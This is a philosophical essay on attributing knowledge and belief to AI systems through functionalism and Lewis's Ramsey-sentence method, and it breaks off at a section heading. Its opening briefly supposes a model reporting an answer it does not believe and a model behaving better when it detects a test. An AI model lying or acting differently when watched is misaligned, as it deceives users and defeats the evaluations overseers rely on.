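# Defining Knowledge and Belief by Their Role, and Attributing Them to AI Systems

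## What it means to say that an AI system knows or believes something

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems with the words they use for one another's minds. A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of France and reads "Paris" will say that the model knows the answer. A researcher who sees a model work out one answer and then report another may say that the model lied, because it believed the first answer. An engineer who finds that a model behaves better in artificial-looking scenarios than in realistic ones may conclude that the model knows someone is testing it.

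The user could replace the remark about France with "the model reliably answers 'Paris'" without losing anything. The charge of lying is harder to reword, because to lie, on the traditional definition, is to say something you believe is false, intending your listener to believe it. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, cites this definition before adopting a looser one of its own. On the traditional definition, a system without beliefs could produce falsehoods but could not lie. The remark about testing also has practical consequences, because if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good conduct in the test is poor evidence of its conduct elsewhere.

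Some researchers now speak of models' beliefs without defending the word. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) opens by suggesting that what models believe may shape what they say and do as much as beliefs shape human conduct. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word fits and found that "belief" usefully describes highly capable models. In general, the more capable the model, the better they could predict its outputs from a belief they had inferred. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, denies that current systems have unified beliefs or intentions, and would reserve such words for "carefully specified functional roles".

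Replacing the word "belief" does not end the dispute, because someone still has to say what a system must have before the new word applies to it. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue from January 2026 by a blogger who signs as Jessica, a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then with "belief-like representation", and finally with "vectors", and the audience objects at every step.

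### Language models and the systems around them

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", for example, it might give "be" the highest probability. A program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Developers train the network on trillions of words of text, adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. While the model processes a text, it turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers of the network revise based on other tokens. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and they change with every input, while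 the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

The text a model receives is its prompt, and the amount it can take in at once, including the conversation so far, is its context window. The answer "Paris" may come from an association that training left in the weights, or from an article about France that the user pasted into the prompt. Lin adds a third source, the files and databases outside the model from which a product copies material into the prompt. A chatbot's supposed belief that someone is testing it would normally depend on the prompt, so it could disappear when the prompt is gone.

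After the first round of training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. Fine-tuning, as Lin stresses, alters the same weights that hold the model's information and skills, so the result is not a neutral mind with a polite filter on top.

An agent is a larger system built around a model. Its software calls the model repeatedly, treats some of the outputs as actions, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results into the next prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the agents of Smallville, a simulated village. Each agent has a running file of English sentences that record what it has observed, and the language model selects relevant entries and uses them to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day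 party, went round the village inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like. The best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its file, which is outside the network. Anyone attributing a belief to an AI system therefore has to specify whether they mean the bare network, the chatbot or the agent, since these may not have the same beliefs, or any.

### Belief and knowledge as attitudes to propositions

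Most contemporary philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. If one person hopes that the Seine will flood and another fears that it will, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true. At any moment, people hold nearly all their beliefs without thinking about them.

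Knowledge requires more than belief. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) explains that knowing something entails both believing it and its being true, while believing something entails neither that it is true nor that one knows it. A system could believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it could not know this, because it is false. The usual further requirement for knowledge is adequate evidence or justification, since a true belief may be only a lucky guess.

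Having beliefs is also a different matter from reasoning about other people's beliefs, which is the ability that psychologists' "theory of mind" tasks measure.

### Functionalism

According to functionalism, a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role, the pattern of its typical causes and effects, and not because of its material. Similarly, a hard drive may be plastic or steel and may use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it stores and returns data for a computer in the right way. A belief, on this account, is a state that typically arises from perception and inference and combines with desires to produce action. For example, someone who wants milk and believes that the shop closes at five sets out at half past four. The state that plays this role in a given creature or machine is called the role's realizer, and realizers may differ between systems. Functionalists commonly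 take the description of the role from common-sense principles about the mind, called platitudes, and use a device called a Ramsey sentence to turn those principles into a definition.

Functionalism grew partly out of the failure of behaviorism. Logical behaviorists held that a statement about someone's mind is equivalent to a statement about how that person is disposed to behave, so that believing it will rain, for example, is being disposed to carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard counterexample: Gene believes that it will rain but leaves the umbrella at home, because Gene enjoys singing in the rain. A belief produces particular behavior only in combination with desires and other beliefs, so functionalists include those other states in the definition.

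Functionalists also care how the behavior comes about. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Someone who judges by conversation alone has to count this machine as a thinker, but a functionalist can look inside, find only a table, and deny that any state in it has the causes and effects of a belief. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally machines of this kind. The models memorize some passages, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

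Functionalism also differs from the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibers, then a creature without such fibers never feels pain, however it is organized. An identity theory of belief would rule out beliefs in AI systems, which have no brains. Functionalism leaves open whether AI systems have beliefs, because a state of a computer could have the causes and effects that define a belief.

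Whether an AI system has beliefs is a more open question on some descriptions of belief's role than on others. The philosopher David Lewis drew his description from common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Lewis's version predicts "more or less directly" that language agents have beliefs, because the agents' designers made the sentences in their files work the way beliefs work according to common sense. Psychofunctionalists draw their description from the scientific study of human cognition instead, and they may well deny that language agents have beliefs, given how little the insides of an agent resemble a human mind.

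### What functionalists hope to leave open

This approach is appealing largely because it may let us settle whether a system believes something without settling three older disputes. One is whether the system is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes "belief*" for belief without any commitment to a conscious aspect, and predicts that people might forgivably forget to pronounce the asterisk. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly ascribes belief and knowledge to AI systems without any commitment to "mind" or "consciousness".

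Another dispute is over whether a state inside a model is about Paris in its own right or only because people interpret it that way. Functionalists would like to postpone this question, but some philosophers think that what a state represents depends partly on what evolution or learning shaped it to do. Two states with different histories could then have the same causes and effects today and still represent different things. The remaining dispute is over how to analyze knowledge, and in particular what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge.

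In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sets aside both consciousness and meaning to ask about belief. He acknowledges that readers who think mental states need content in some demanding sense may reasonably find the case incomplete. He still thinks belief suits this approach because it is a relatively "shallow" concept, which people apply based on stable patterns of behavior with little regard to the mechanism behind them. He contrasts it with nausea, a "deep" concept tied to particular bodily processes.

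### The argument from role

Put together, these ideas yield an argument:

1. Belief is whatever state plays the belief role.
2. The belief role can be specified without mentioning consciousness.
3. This system has a state that plays the belief role.
4. So this system believes.

Premises 1 and 3 alone entail the conclusion. Premise 2 lets an investigator establish premise 3 without first finding out whether the system is conscious. It does not imply that unconscious believers exist. Perhaps only conscious beings can play the role, in which case any system that satisfied premise 3 would also be conscious.

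Premise 1 would be false if something played the role but plainly had no beliefs, or had beliefs without playing the role. Block worried that a role drawn from common sense requires so little that the economy of Bolivia could fill it. A functionalist can respond by adding detail to the role, but too many details specific to humans would exclude every machine by definition.

Premise 2 fails if an essential part of the role involves experience. Schwitzgebel has argued that believing something consists partly in dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise on learning that it is false. On that view, a system with the right behavior and reasoning but no experience is at best a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if advanced aliens made contact, people could know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This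 is a good reason to think that people can attribute beliefs to a system without first settling whether it is conscious, but a weaker reason to attribute them to a system that everyone agrees has no experience.

Premise 3 has to be tested empirically, case by case. Investigators might find that a network carries information about whether a statement is true but never uses it, or that a model's answers vary so much with the wording of the question that no single state produces them. Evidence that a model has a state that plays the belief role for "Paris is the capital of France" is not evidence that it has one for "someone is testing me". To show that a model lied, investigators need to find a state whose content is contrary to the model's statement and which was operating when the model made it.

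Even a sound argument of this form shows only that the model believes a proposition. To show that the model knows it, one must also show that the proposition is true and that any other conditions for knowledge are met.

### Shanahan's warning

*Talking About Large Language Models*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), is the best-known caution against saying that AI systems know or believe things. Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might say that both of them knew, but Bob understands that she asked him a question, wants to inform her, and could check his answer by consulting a book, asking an expert or going to look. BOT has no intention of informing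 her and no way to check.

Shanahan is strictest about the bare network, which he says "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it does is predict sequences. Even if it knows which words tend to follow which, he argues, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world. He allows that a model stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

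The weakest part of the case is the inference that a system knows nothing because it was trained to predict text. Millière and Buckner call this type of reasoning the redescription fallacy, the error of treating a system's training objective as a complete account of what the system does. A network trained to predict text may have developed internal states that track whether statements are true, and the only way to find out is to examine the trained network. Shevlin similarly argues that describing a model in terms of matrix multiplication does not show that it has no beliefs, any more than a neuroscientist's account of a brain shows that a person has none.

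In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading of his earlier work on which a model is "just" a token predictor and so cannot believe. He says he was asking when it is appropriate to use a word, and "belief" applies most naturally to a creature that finds things out and adjusts what it does and says. A person asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over and look, but a text-only chatbot cannot, even if it converses as well as a human.

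This leaves room for other systems. Shanahan orders systems from the bare model to the chatbot, then models that take in images, models that retrieve web pages or run code, and finally models that control a robot or an avatar. He writes that "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. In 2022 he was more guarded, and urged as much care with robots as with chatbots. His example was SayCan, in which a language model proposed household actions for a robot, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used sensor data to judge whether each action was feasible.

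A functionalist can accept much of this. The ability to revise one's statements in light of evidence consists of causes and effects, so the description of the belief role can include it. BOT then does not satisfy premise 3, but a system that can investigate may. Shanahan's other consideration is harder for a functionalist to accommodate. He holds that talk of belief among humans rests on a shared way of life and a common evolutionary past, which AI systems lack. If that background were necessary for belief, a machine could match a person in every present cause and effect and still not believe, so premise 1 would be false. Shanahan treats the missing background as a reason to choose words carefully, and does not claim that belief requires it.

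BOT no longer closely resembles the systems people use. Lin describes current products as combining a model with tools, retrieval, stored memory and loops of action, which puts many of them some way up Shanahan's ladder. A system's position on the ladder can still differ from one proposition to another. For example, an agent that can look up Burundi on a map may have no way to find out whether someone is testing it.

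## How a Ramsey sentence defines a term by its role

Functionalists use a method from the philosophy of science to define belief by its role without circularity. They need it because belief's role is to combine with desire to produce action, and desire's role is described in terms of belief in the same way, so a person who understood neither word would learn little from the two descriptions.

Frank Ramsey set out the method in "Theories", a paper written in 1929 and published in 1931, after his death. It applies to any theory that introduces a new term. According to an old theory of combustion, for example, everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes during burning. Ramsey proposed replacing the new term with a variable and claiming only that something fits the description. The theory then claims that there is something that is present in everything that burns and that escapes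 during burning. Philosophers now call this claim the theory's Ramsey sentence. It has all the consequences of the original theory, apart from those that contain the word "phlogiston".

Rudolf Carnap rediscovered the idea in the mid-1950s, apparently unaware of Ramsey's paper, as Raatikainen recounts in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*. Carnap paired the Ramsey sentence with a conditional, called the Carnap sentence: if anything fits the theory's description of phlogiston, phlogiston does. The Carnap sentence implies nothing that an experiment could check, not even that phlogiston exists. Carnap took it to give the meaning of the new term, and the Ramsey sentence to give the theory's factual content. Together the two sentences are equivalent to the original theory.

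### Lewis's detective

David Lewis turned this into a way of defining terms. He worked out the logic in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and extended it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). The second paper begins with a murder in a country house. A detective tells the people gathered there that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. According to the detective, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 on Tuesday night, and so on.

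Nobody has heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, and the detective does not explain them. The listeners still understand them, because X is whoever did the things the story ascribes to X. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This conclusion follows deductively from the meanings of the names and the facts about the three suspects.

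Lewis calls the newly introduced terms T-terms and all the others O-terms. The O-terms need not describe observations. They can include mathematical terms and words such as "because", provided the audience already understands them.

In Lewis's notation, T[t] is the theory's postulate, the whole story written as one sentence. The letter t stands for the list of new terms, here "X", "Y" and "Z". Replacing them with variables gives T[x], the same story with blanks in place of the names. A realization of the theory is any list of things that makes the story true when their names fill the blanks. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∃! means "there is exactly one", the arrow means "if … then", and ι, the Greek letter iota, means "the".

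| Name | Formula | In the detective's case |
|---|---|---|
| Postulate | T[t] | X, Y and Z did all this |
| Ramsey sentence | ∃x T[x] | Some three people did all this |
| Carnap sentence | ∃x T[x] → T[t] | If some three people did all this, X, Y and Z did |
| Unique realization | ∃!x T[x] | Exactly one trio did all this |
| Definition | t = ιx T[x] | X, Y and Z are the trio that did all this |

Lewis replaced the Carnap sentence with the definition in the last row because he thought Carnap was wrong about two cases. If nothing fits the theory, the Carnap sentence leaves open what the new terms name, whereas people say without hesitation that there is no such thing as phlogiston. If several trios fit, the Carnap sentence implies that the terms name the members of one trio but doesn't settle which. Lewis held that in both cases the terms name nothing. They still have a meaning, as "Santa Claus"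 does, because we know what they would name if exactly one trio fitted.

The demand for a unique realization makes the theory slightly stronger than its Ramsey sentence. To test whether speakers intend this demand, Lewis proposed asking whether scientists would call their theory false if they learned that two different sets of entities satisfied it. Lewis is right about what they meant if they would call it false, and Carnap is right if they would call it true.

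### Belief and desire in a weather station

Lewis applies the method to the mind by treating common-sense psychology as the theory, its platitudes as the postulate, and words such as "belief" and "pain" as the T-terms. He concedes that the story of someone introducing these words by proposing a theory is a myth, but he calls it a "good myth" if the words mean what they would mean had it been true. His working hypothesis, which he admits he has not tested, is that the myth is good. His one piece of evidence is that the platitudes seem true by definition, which would explain why many philosophers found behaviorism plausible.

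A toy version of the theory needs only two platitudes:

1. Evidence that p tends to cause belief that p.
2. Desiring p while believing that act a brings about p tends to cause a.

Here p stands for any proposition and a for any act. Replacing "belief" with x and "desire" with y gives the Ramsey sentence:

∃x ∃y ∀p ∀a [ (E(p) ⇒ x(p)) & ((y(p) & x(a brings about p)) ⇒ Do(a)) ]

The symbol ∀ means "for every", & means "and", and the double arrow means "tends to cause". E(p) means that the system has evidence that p, x(p) means that it is in state x toward p, and Do(a) means that it does a. In English, the formula means that there are two states, x and y, that meet two conditions. First, evidence for any proposition tends to put a system in x toward that proposition. Second, if a system is in y toward a proposition and in x toward the proposition that some act would bring it about, the two states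 together tend to cause that act. The words "belief" and "desire" no longer appear. The remaining words, such as "evidence" and "act", are O-terms, which the toy theory takes for granted.

The theory needs only one variable, x, for belief. This is because Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The phrase "for every p" then covers the individual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining or that snow is white, so they don't need separate variables. The realizer of x must therefore work in the same way for all the propositions that the system can handle, and a component that responded only to rain could not be the realizer.

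An imaginary automatic weather station has two files of English sentences. When its sensors detect something, a program writes a sentence about it in the memory file. The station has tried out its equipment and sensed the results, so the memory file includes "Switching on the heater clears ice from the lens". An operator writes the station's current aims in the goal file. A second program compares the files, and when an act would, according to the memory file, bring about a result in the goal file, the station performs that act. When the operator adds "Ice is cleared from the lens" to the goal file, the station switches on the heater.

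Let x stand for having a sentence in the memory file that expresses p, and let y stand for having one in the goal file. Both platitudes are then true of the station, for any proposition it has a sentence for. If we swap the files, the first platitude is false, because the sensors write nothing in the goal file. So the memory file holds the station's beliefs, and the goal file holds its desires.

Neither file would qualify for its label without the other. If a station had a memory file but no goals, nothing would combine with the stored sentences to produce acts, so on this theory it would have no beliefs, however much information it stored. Lewis remarks that the mental terms stand or fall together. The method works like solving two equations with two unknowns. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 fixes x by itself, but together they fix both numbers. Similarly, belief and desire are the first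 and second members of the only pair of states that satisfies both platitudes. Neither definition contains the word "belief" or "desire", so neither is circular.

Lewis's 1970 example was also a machine. Someone first explains its behavior by naming several internal states and stating how each input changes the machine's state and what output results. Later, engineers work out the mechanism and find which physical states behave as the explanation describes. If no other set of states does, it follows that these are the named states, as it did for Plum and his accomplices. Engineers who inspected the weather station would likewise deduce what its beliefs were.

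### When the fit is imperfect or more than one thing fits

The toy theory is too weak to pick out the memory file if the station's software is slightly more complicated. Suppose each new sentence spends a fraction of a second in a buffer before the program copies it into the memory file. Evidence puts the sentence in the buffer, and the sentence then helps cause action by way of the memory file, so the buffer satisfies both platitudes too. A third platitude, that beliefs tend to last after the evidence has gone, would exclude the buffer. But adding platitudes makes a theory stronger, and as Lewis observed in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

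Common sense is also likely to be wrong in places. If the detective said 11:17 but should have said 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, yet the listeners would still take "X" to name Plum. Lewis calls Plum, Peacock and Mustard a near-realization of the story. He lets the terms name the members of the nearest near-realization if it is near enough and no other is equally near. For mental terms, he writes this tolerance into the postulate, which becomes a disjunction of all the conjunctions of most of the platitudes. With three platitudes A, B and C, a pair of states would have to satisfy A and B, or A and C, or B and C. The buffer would then qualify again, since it fails only the platitude about lasting, but the memory file satisfies all three and so remains the nearest fit.

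There is no precise rule for how closely something must fit a term's role to deserve the name. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), suggests that it may be indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from the phlogiston theory, names oxygen or nothing. He was confident that human beings have states that fit the common-sense roles well enough to deserve their names. That confidence rests on thousands of years of people observing one another, and we have no comparable evidence about a new kind of machine. If nothing in a system comes close to fitting the role of belief, the system has no beliefs.

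In the 1970s Lewis held that a term with two equally good candidates names nothing, but by 1994 he was inclined to call it ambiguous. The later view gives a better result for AI systems, where engineers often duplicate components. Suppose a station has two memory files, both of which receive every report and either of which may guide action. On the earlier view, adding the second file would leave the station with no beliefs. On the later view, "belief" is ambiguous between the files, which causes no problem until their contents differ.

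Some apparent ties disappear under a better description. Lewis imagines two calculators of the same design, in which a switch selects the register that holds the number to carry. One machine uses register A and the other uses register B. He argues that the same state plays the role in both machines, because in each it is a state of whichever register the switch selects. Similarly, two neural networks might store the same information in different units and still share a realizer under a more general description.

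### The role and its realizer

The word "belief" can now mean either the property of having some state that plays the belief role or the particular state that plays it. "Poison", an example that Raatikainen adapts from the philosopher David Armstrong, is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the property of killing an organism on entering it, which arsenic and cyanide share, or the particular substance that has this property. In the station, the state that plays the belief role is the presence of a sentence in a file, and in a person it is presumably some pattern of neural activity.

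Lewis uses "belief" for the realizer, the state that plays the role. Human belief and station belief are then different states, but a person and a station both believe, because each is in the state that plays the role for its kind. Many functionalists instead use "belief" for the property the two share, that of being in some state that plays the role. Lewis called their mistake superficial, since "they have the right properties in mind", but he argued against it. Beliefs cause actions, and he denied that such a miscellaneous property could cause anything. Citing it as a cause would be like saying that some meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora.

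Raatikainen argues for the opposite conclusion. In the example, John assents to his boss's proposal because he wants to please the boss. Without that desire, he would not have assented. But he would still have assented if the desire had taken a different physical form, so its particular physical form made no difference. If causes are difference-makers, the desire is a better candidate for the cause than the physical state that realizes it. On either usage, a discovery about the realizer in one system has to be established separately for any other system.

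### Which population an AI system belongs to

On the account so far, a state is a belief because of what it does in the system that has it. Lewis came to think this was too strict. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) he imagined a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects, and a Martian whose pain has the usual ones but is the inflation of cavities in his feet. To allow for both, he defined pain by the role a state typically plays in a population. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain when members of the population are in it. An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays this role in other people, and the Martian is in pain because he is in the state that plays it in other Martians.

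Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out the four considerations that Lewis used to choose the population. Preferably, the population is human, the individual belongs to it, the individual is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Lewis gave no explicit weights, and Alward argues that no weights give the right answers. An artificially intelligent robot belongs to the population of similarly designed robots and is typical of it, but such robots do not form a natural kind. The human population meets the other two considerations, being human and being a natural kind, so the robot population is chosen only if being typical counts for more than being human. The madman's case requires the reverse weighting. If humans belong to a larger biological genus, and the madman's state works in most of its members as it does in him, the human population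 is chosen only if being human counts for more.

The contradiction depends on giving equal weight to whether an individual belongs to a population and whether that population is a natural kind. If belonging counts for much more, the robots easily win their comparison, and being human can still decide the madman's case. This repair seems reasonable, since it is hard to see why a population that excludes the robot should be considered at all.

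Artificial systems raise a further difficulty. Suppose that one weather station has a fault and never consults its memory file when it acts. This station has no beliefs, although the analogy with the madman suggests that its stored sentences are beliefs because such sentences play the role in other stations of that design. The station belongs both to the population of stations of its design and to the population of stations with the same fault, but it is typical only of the second. The madman also belongs to a population of similar madmen, but that population doesn't count because it is neither the human population nor a natural kind. Neither population of stations has those advantages, so the relevant one is the one the station is typical of, and stored sentences don't play the role of beliefs there.

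A defender of Lewis could group machines by shared design, as animals are grouped by species. They would then have to decide whether a language model's design is its general architecture, the network produced by the first round of training, or the version that the developer later fine-tuned. If fine-tuning stopped a state from guiding a model's answers, that state might count as belief relative to the original network but not relative to the fine-tuned version.

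Making belief depend on a population has another odd consequence, which Schwitzgebel (2011) points out in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*. The madman could end his pain by killing everyone normal, because his own reactions would then be typical. In the same way, scrapping every sound station could change what the faulty one believes without touching it. Counting the dead or scrapped members of the population would prevent this, but then the individual's state would depend on a history that may have left no trace in it. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists must accept this kind of dependence on outside facts, deny that the madman is in pain, or deny that the Martian is. For AI systems, denying that there is mad belief seems the easiest option to accept. An investigator can then ask what a state does in the system at hand, and needs to choose a population only for a system whose states have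 stopped playing their usual role.

### Whether platitudes fix meanings

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words do not get their reference from the descriptions speakers associate with them. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke argued that if an unknown man called Schmidt turned out to have done the work, "Gödel" would still name Gödel, because today's uses of the name trace back to him through a chain of earlier uses. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, and argued that this liquid would not be water. If "belief" works this way, it refers to whatever kind of state people actually have when they believe things. A state in a machine could then satisfy every platitude about belief without being a belief.

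Descriptivists reply that the chain of uses can be part of the description. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, a blog post, suggests that a defining theory may include, for example, the clause that Aristotle stands at the causal origin of our use of the name "Aristotle". This reply preserves the method of definition, but it might still rule out beliefs in machines, since a clause tying "belief" to the state at the origin of human usage might exclude everything without neurons. Whether there is such a clause depends on how people use the word. People defer to chemists about what is really water, but most would probably say that the aliens in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example have beliefs without first learning what their brains are like. If so, the ordinary meaning of "belief" is closer to a role than to a hidden composition.

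Kripke also argued that a word such as "pain" is a rigid designator, meaning that it names the same thing in every possible situation. If an identity between two rigid designators is true, it holds in every situation in which they refer. Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* summarizes the argument as saying that identities between mental and physical states are false because they could conceivably be false. Lewis denied that "pain" is rigid. He asked readers to compare an occasion when they were in severe pain with a situation in which some other state played the same role in them. They could not tell the two apart, yet if "pain" were rigid they would have been in pain in only one of them.

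Raatikainen's doubts are about the method itself, which philosophers call the Canberra Plan after the city where many of its supporters worked. Some of these doubts are technical, including the worry that Ramsey sentences are too easily true. Some theories make factual claims even though their Ramsey sentences are truths of logic. This is a problem for Carnap because the Ramsey sentence is the "if" part of the Carnap sentence, and the theory is the "then" part. When the "if" part is bound to be true, the Carnap sentence is equivalent to the theory, so evidence against the theory is also evidence against a sentence that was supposed to be true by definition. Lewis's version starts from the stronger condition that exactly one thing fits, which need not be a truth of logic even when the Ramsey sentence is. Raatikainen replies that this condition is usually false in a large enough domain, because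 so many arbitrary sets of objects also fit. The reply has less force against the toy theory, because its variables stand for states that have effects, and arbitrary sets have none.

Raatikainen also doubts that everyone shares a stable list of platitudes, and suspects that most members of a community may not know them all. By 1994 Lewis had already withdrawn his earlier suggestion that one could simply collect the platitudes, and he compared common-sense psychology to grammar, whose rules speakers follow without being able to state them. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* points out that philosophers have meant very different things by "platitude", from everything we accept about a subject to what nobody competent with the word could deny. An objection to one of these conceptions may leave the method intact.

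The objection most relevant to AI concerns the step from a role to its realizer. We describe the role in common-sense terms such as "seeing that the boss is present" and "assenting". The boss may be present in the room or on a screen, and people can assent in many ways, so Raatikainen doubts that anyone could recognize the role in a description of the world in the language of physics. Lewis offered a partial answer. We can describe kicking a ball to a teammate, without mentioning the player's mind, as moving in a way that would get the ball to the teammate if both were suitably placed.

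Raatikainen prefers to study the levels side by side and establish the connections between them by experiment. A functionalist about belief can agree, because the method requires only that investigators find out somehow which state plays the role. Engineers who know every number in a neural network are in the position Raatikainen describes. Before they can look for its beliefs, they have to decide which of its inputs are evidence, what those inputs are evidence for, and which of its outputs are acts.

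## The common-sense principles that define belief

Common sense contains many more platitudes about belief than the two in the toy theory of the weather station, and whether an AI system counts as having beliefs can depend on which ones the definition includes. When Lewis proposed collecting them in 1972, he suggested that many would share a form: someone who is in certain mental states and receives certain stimuli tends, with some probability, to go into certain other mental states and behave in certain ways. He included only principles that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, because he took the meanings of our words to be shared knowledge of this kind. This excludes principles about neurons, so the definition cannot require a believer to have neurons.

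### Six kinds of principle

Lewis only ever sketched these principles, as Elliott (2023) points out in *Radical Misinterpretation*. Those about belief fall into roughly six kinds.

| Kind | Principle | Example | Apparent exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to evidence | People tend to believe what their senses show them | Ana hears rain on the roof and comes to believe that it is raining | A father sees his son take the money and still cannot believe it |
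| Inference | People tend to believe what plainly follows from their other beliefs | Ana believes that the museum shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday, so she believes that it is shut | Ben believes the same two things and sets out for the museum |
| Guidance of action | People tend to do what they believe will get them what they want | Ana wants to catch her train, believes that it leaves from platform 2 and goes there | Ben believes that the spider is harmless, wants to finish his breakfast and runs from the room |
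| Sincere assertion | People who mean to be honest tend to say what they believe | Ana tells a colleague that the meeting is on Tuesday | Ben honestly says that his children are equally clever, but treats one of them as slow |
| Stability | A belief tends to last, and not to depend on how someone words the question | Ana answers "Tuesday" this morning and again tonight, and says yes to "Is it on Tuesday?" | Pierre thinks that "Londres" is pretty and that London is ugly, not realizing that they are one city |
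| Revision | People tend to drop a belief when they learn that it is false | Ana reads that the meeting is now on Thursday and stops believing that it is on Tuesday | A juror learns that a witness lied, but the testimony still sways her |

A tendency can have occasional exceptions, so Ben can still believe the museum is closed even if he once goes there absent-mindedly. Lewis also allowed for people who are never typical, such as a resolute deceiver, who always acts as if he had different beliefs, and a total paralytic, who has beliefs but cannot act on them. Both count as believers because the same inner states work in the usual way in other people.

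Saul Kripke's example of Pierre is a reason to word the stability principle more carefully. Lewis argues that Pierre could not correct his mistake by thinking alone, because he lacks the information that the pretty city and the ugly one are the same. The principle should therefore require a belief to be stable only across wordings that the believer recognizes as equivalent. An AI system that answers a question one way in French and another in English might be like Pierre, or it might have no belief on the matter, and those two answers alone would not be enough to tell which.

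Most people think babies and animals have beliefs even though they never assert anything, so assertion cannot be essential to belief. Making statements is most of what a chatbot does, and its fluency is evidence that it satisfies the principle linking belief to assertion, but this is the principle that believers can most easily do without.

### Tacit principles and standards of rationality

In a 1973 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis set a modest test for a proposed principle. Once someone else has formulated and explained it, an ordinary person should recognize it as something they believed all along. Lewis later came to regard these principles as tacit, like the rules of grammar. The six principles are therefore a hypothesis about what people rely on, and people's reactions to particular predictions and explanations could give reason to correct it.

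The tacit principles can be subtler than any platitude, and Lewis treated standards of rationality as the central ones. People expect one another to act sensibly given what they believe and want, and to believe sensible things given what they have seen. They also expect some wants and not others. Lewis remarked that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. He required only enough rationality for people's conduct to make sense overall, since everyone knows that people are forgetful and inconsistent.

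Lewis thought that a systematic version of these standards would resemble Bayesian decision theory, although he considered that theory too idealized to describe people exactly. It represents how strongly someone believes each proposition by a probability, P, and how much they want each outcome by a utility, U. Suppose Ana thinks that her train is equally likely to leave from platform 1 or platform 2. The departure board, which she takes to be right 95% of the time, shows platform 2. Her new probability that the train leaves from platform 2 is

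P(2 | board) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

If catching the train is worth 10 to her and missing it is worth 0, going to platform 2 has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and going to platform 1 has one of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she goes to platform 2. In Lewis's simplified picture, an inner state is the system of beliefs and desires given by P and U only if, whatever evidence e arrives, it leads to the behavior that maximizes expected utility according to U and the updated probabilities P(· | e). This condition covers much of what the principles about evidence, inference, action and revision require.

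The condition applies to the whole system of beliefs and desires, because Lewis thought common sense includes little about how the system divides into parts. A map may show that one suburb is east of another, but no scrap of it shows only that. If mental representation is like a map, Lewis writes, then "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and we have beliefs the way we have the blues. If it is like a page of sentences, each sentence can be one belief. Language models are connectionist networks, which Lewis said are even less like a page of writing than a map is.

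### What makes a state a belief that p and not that q

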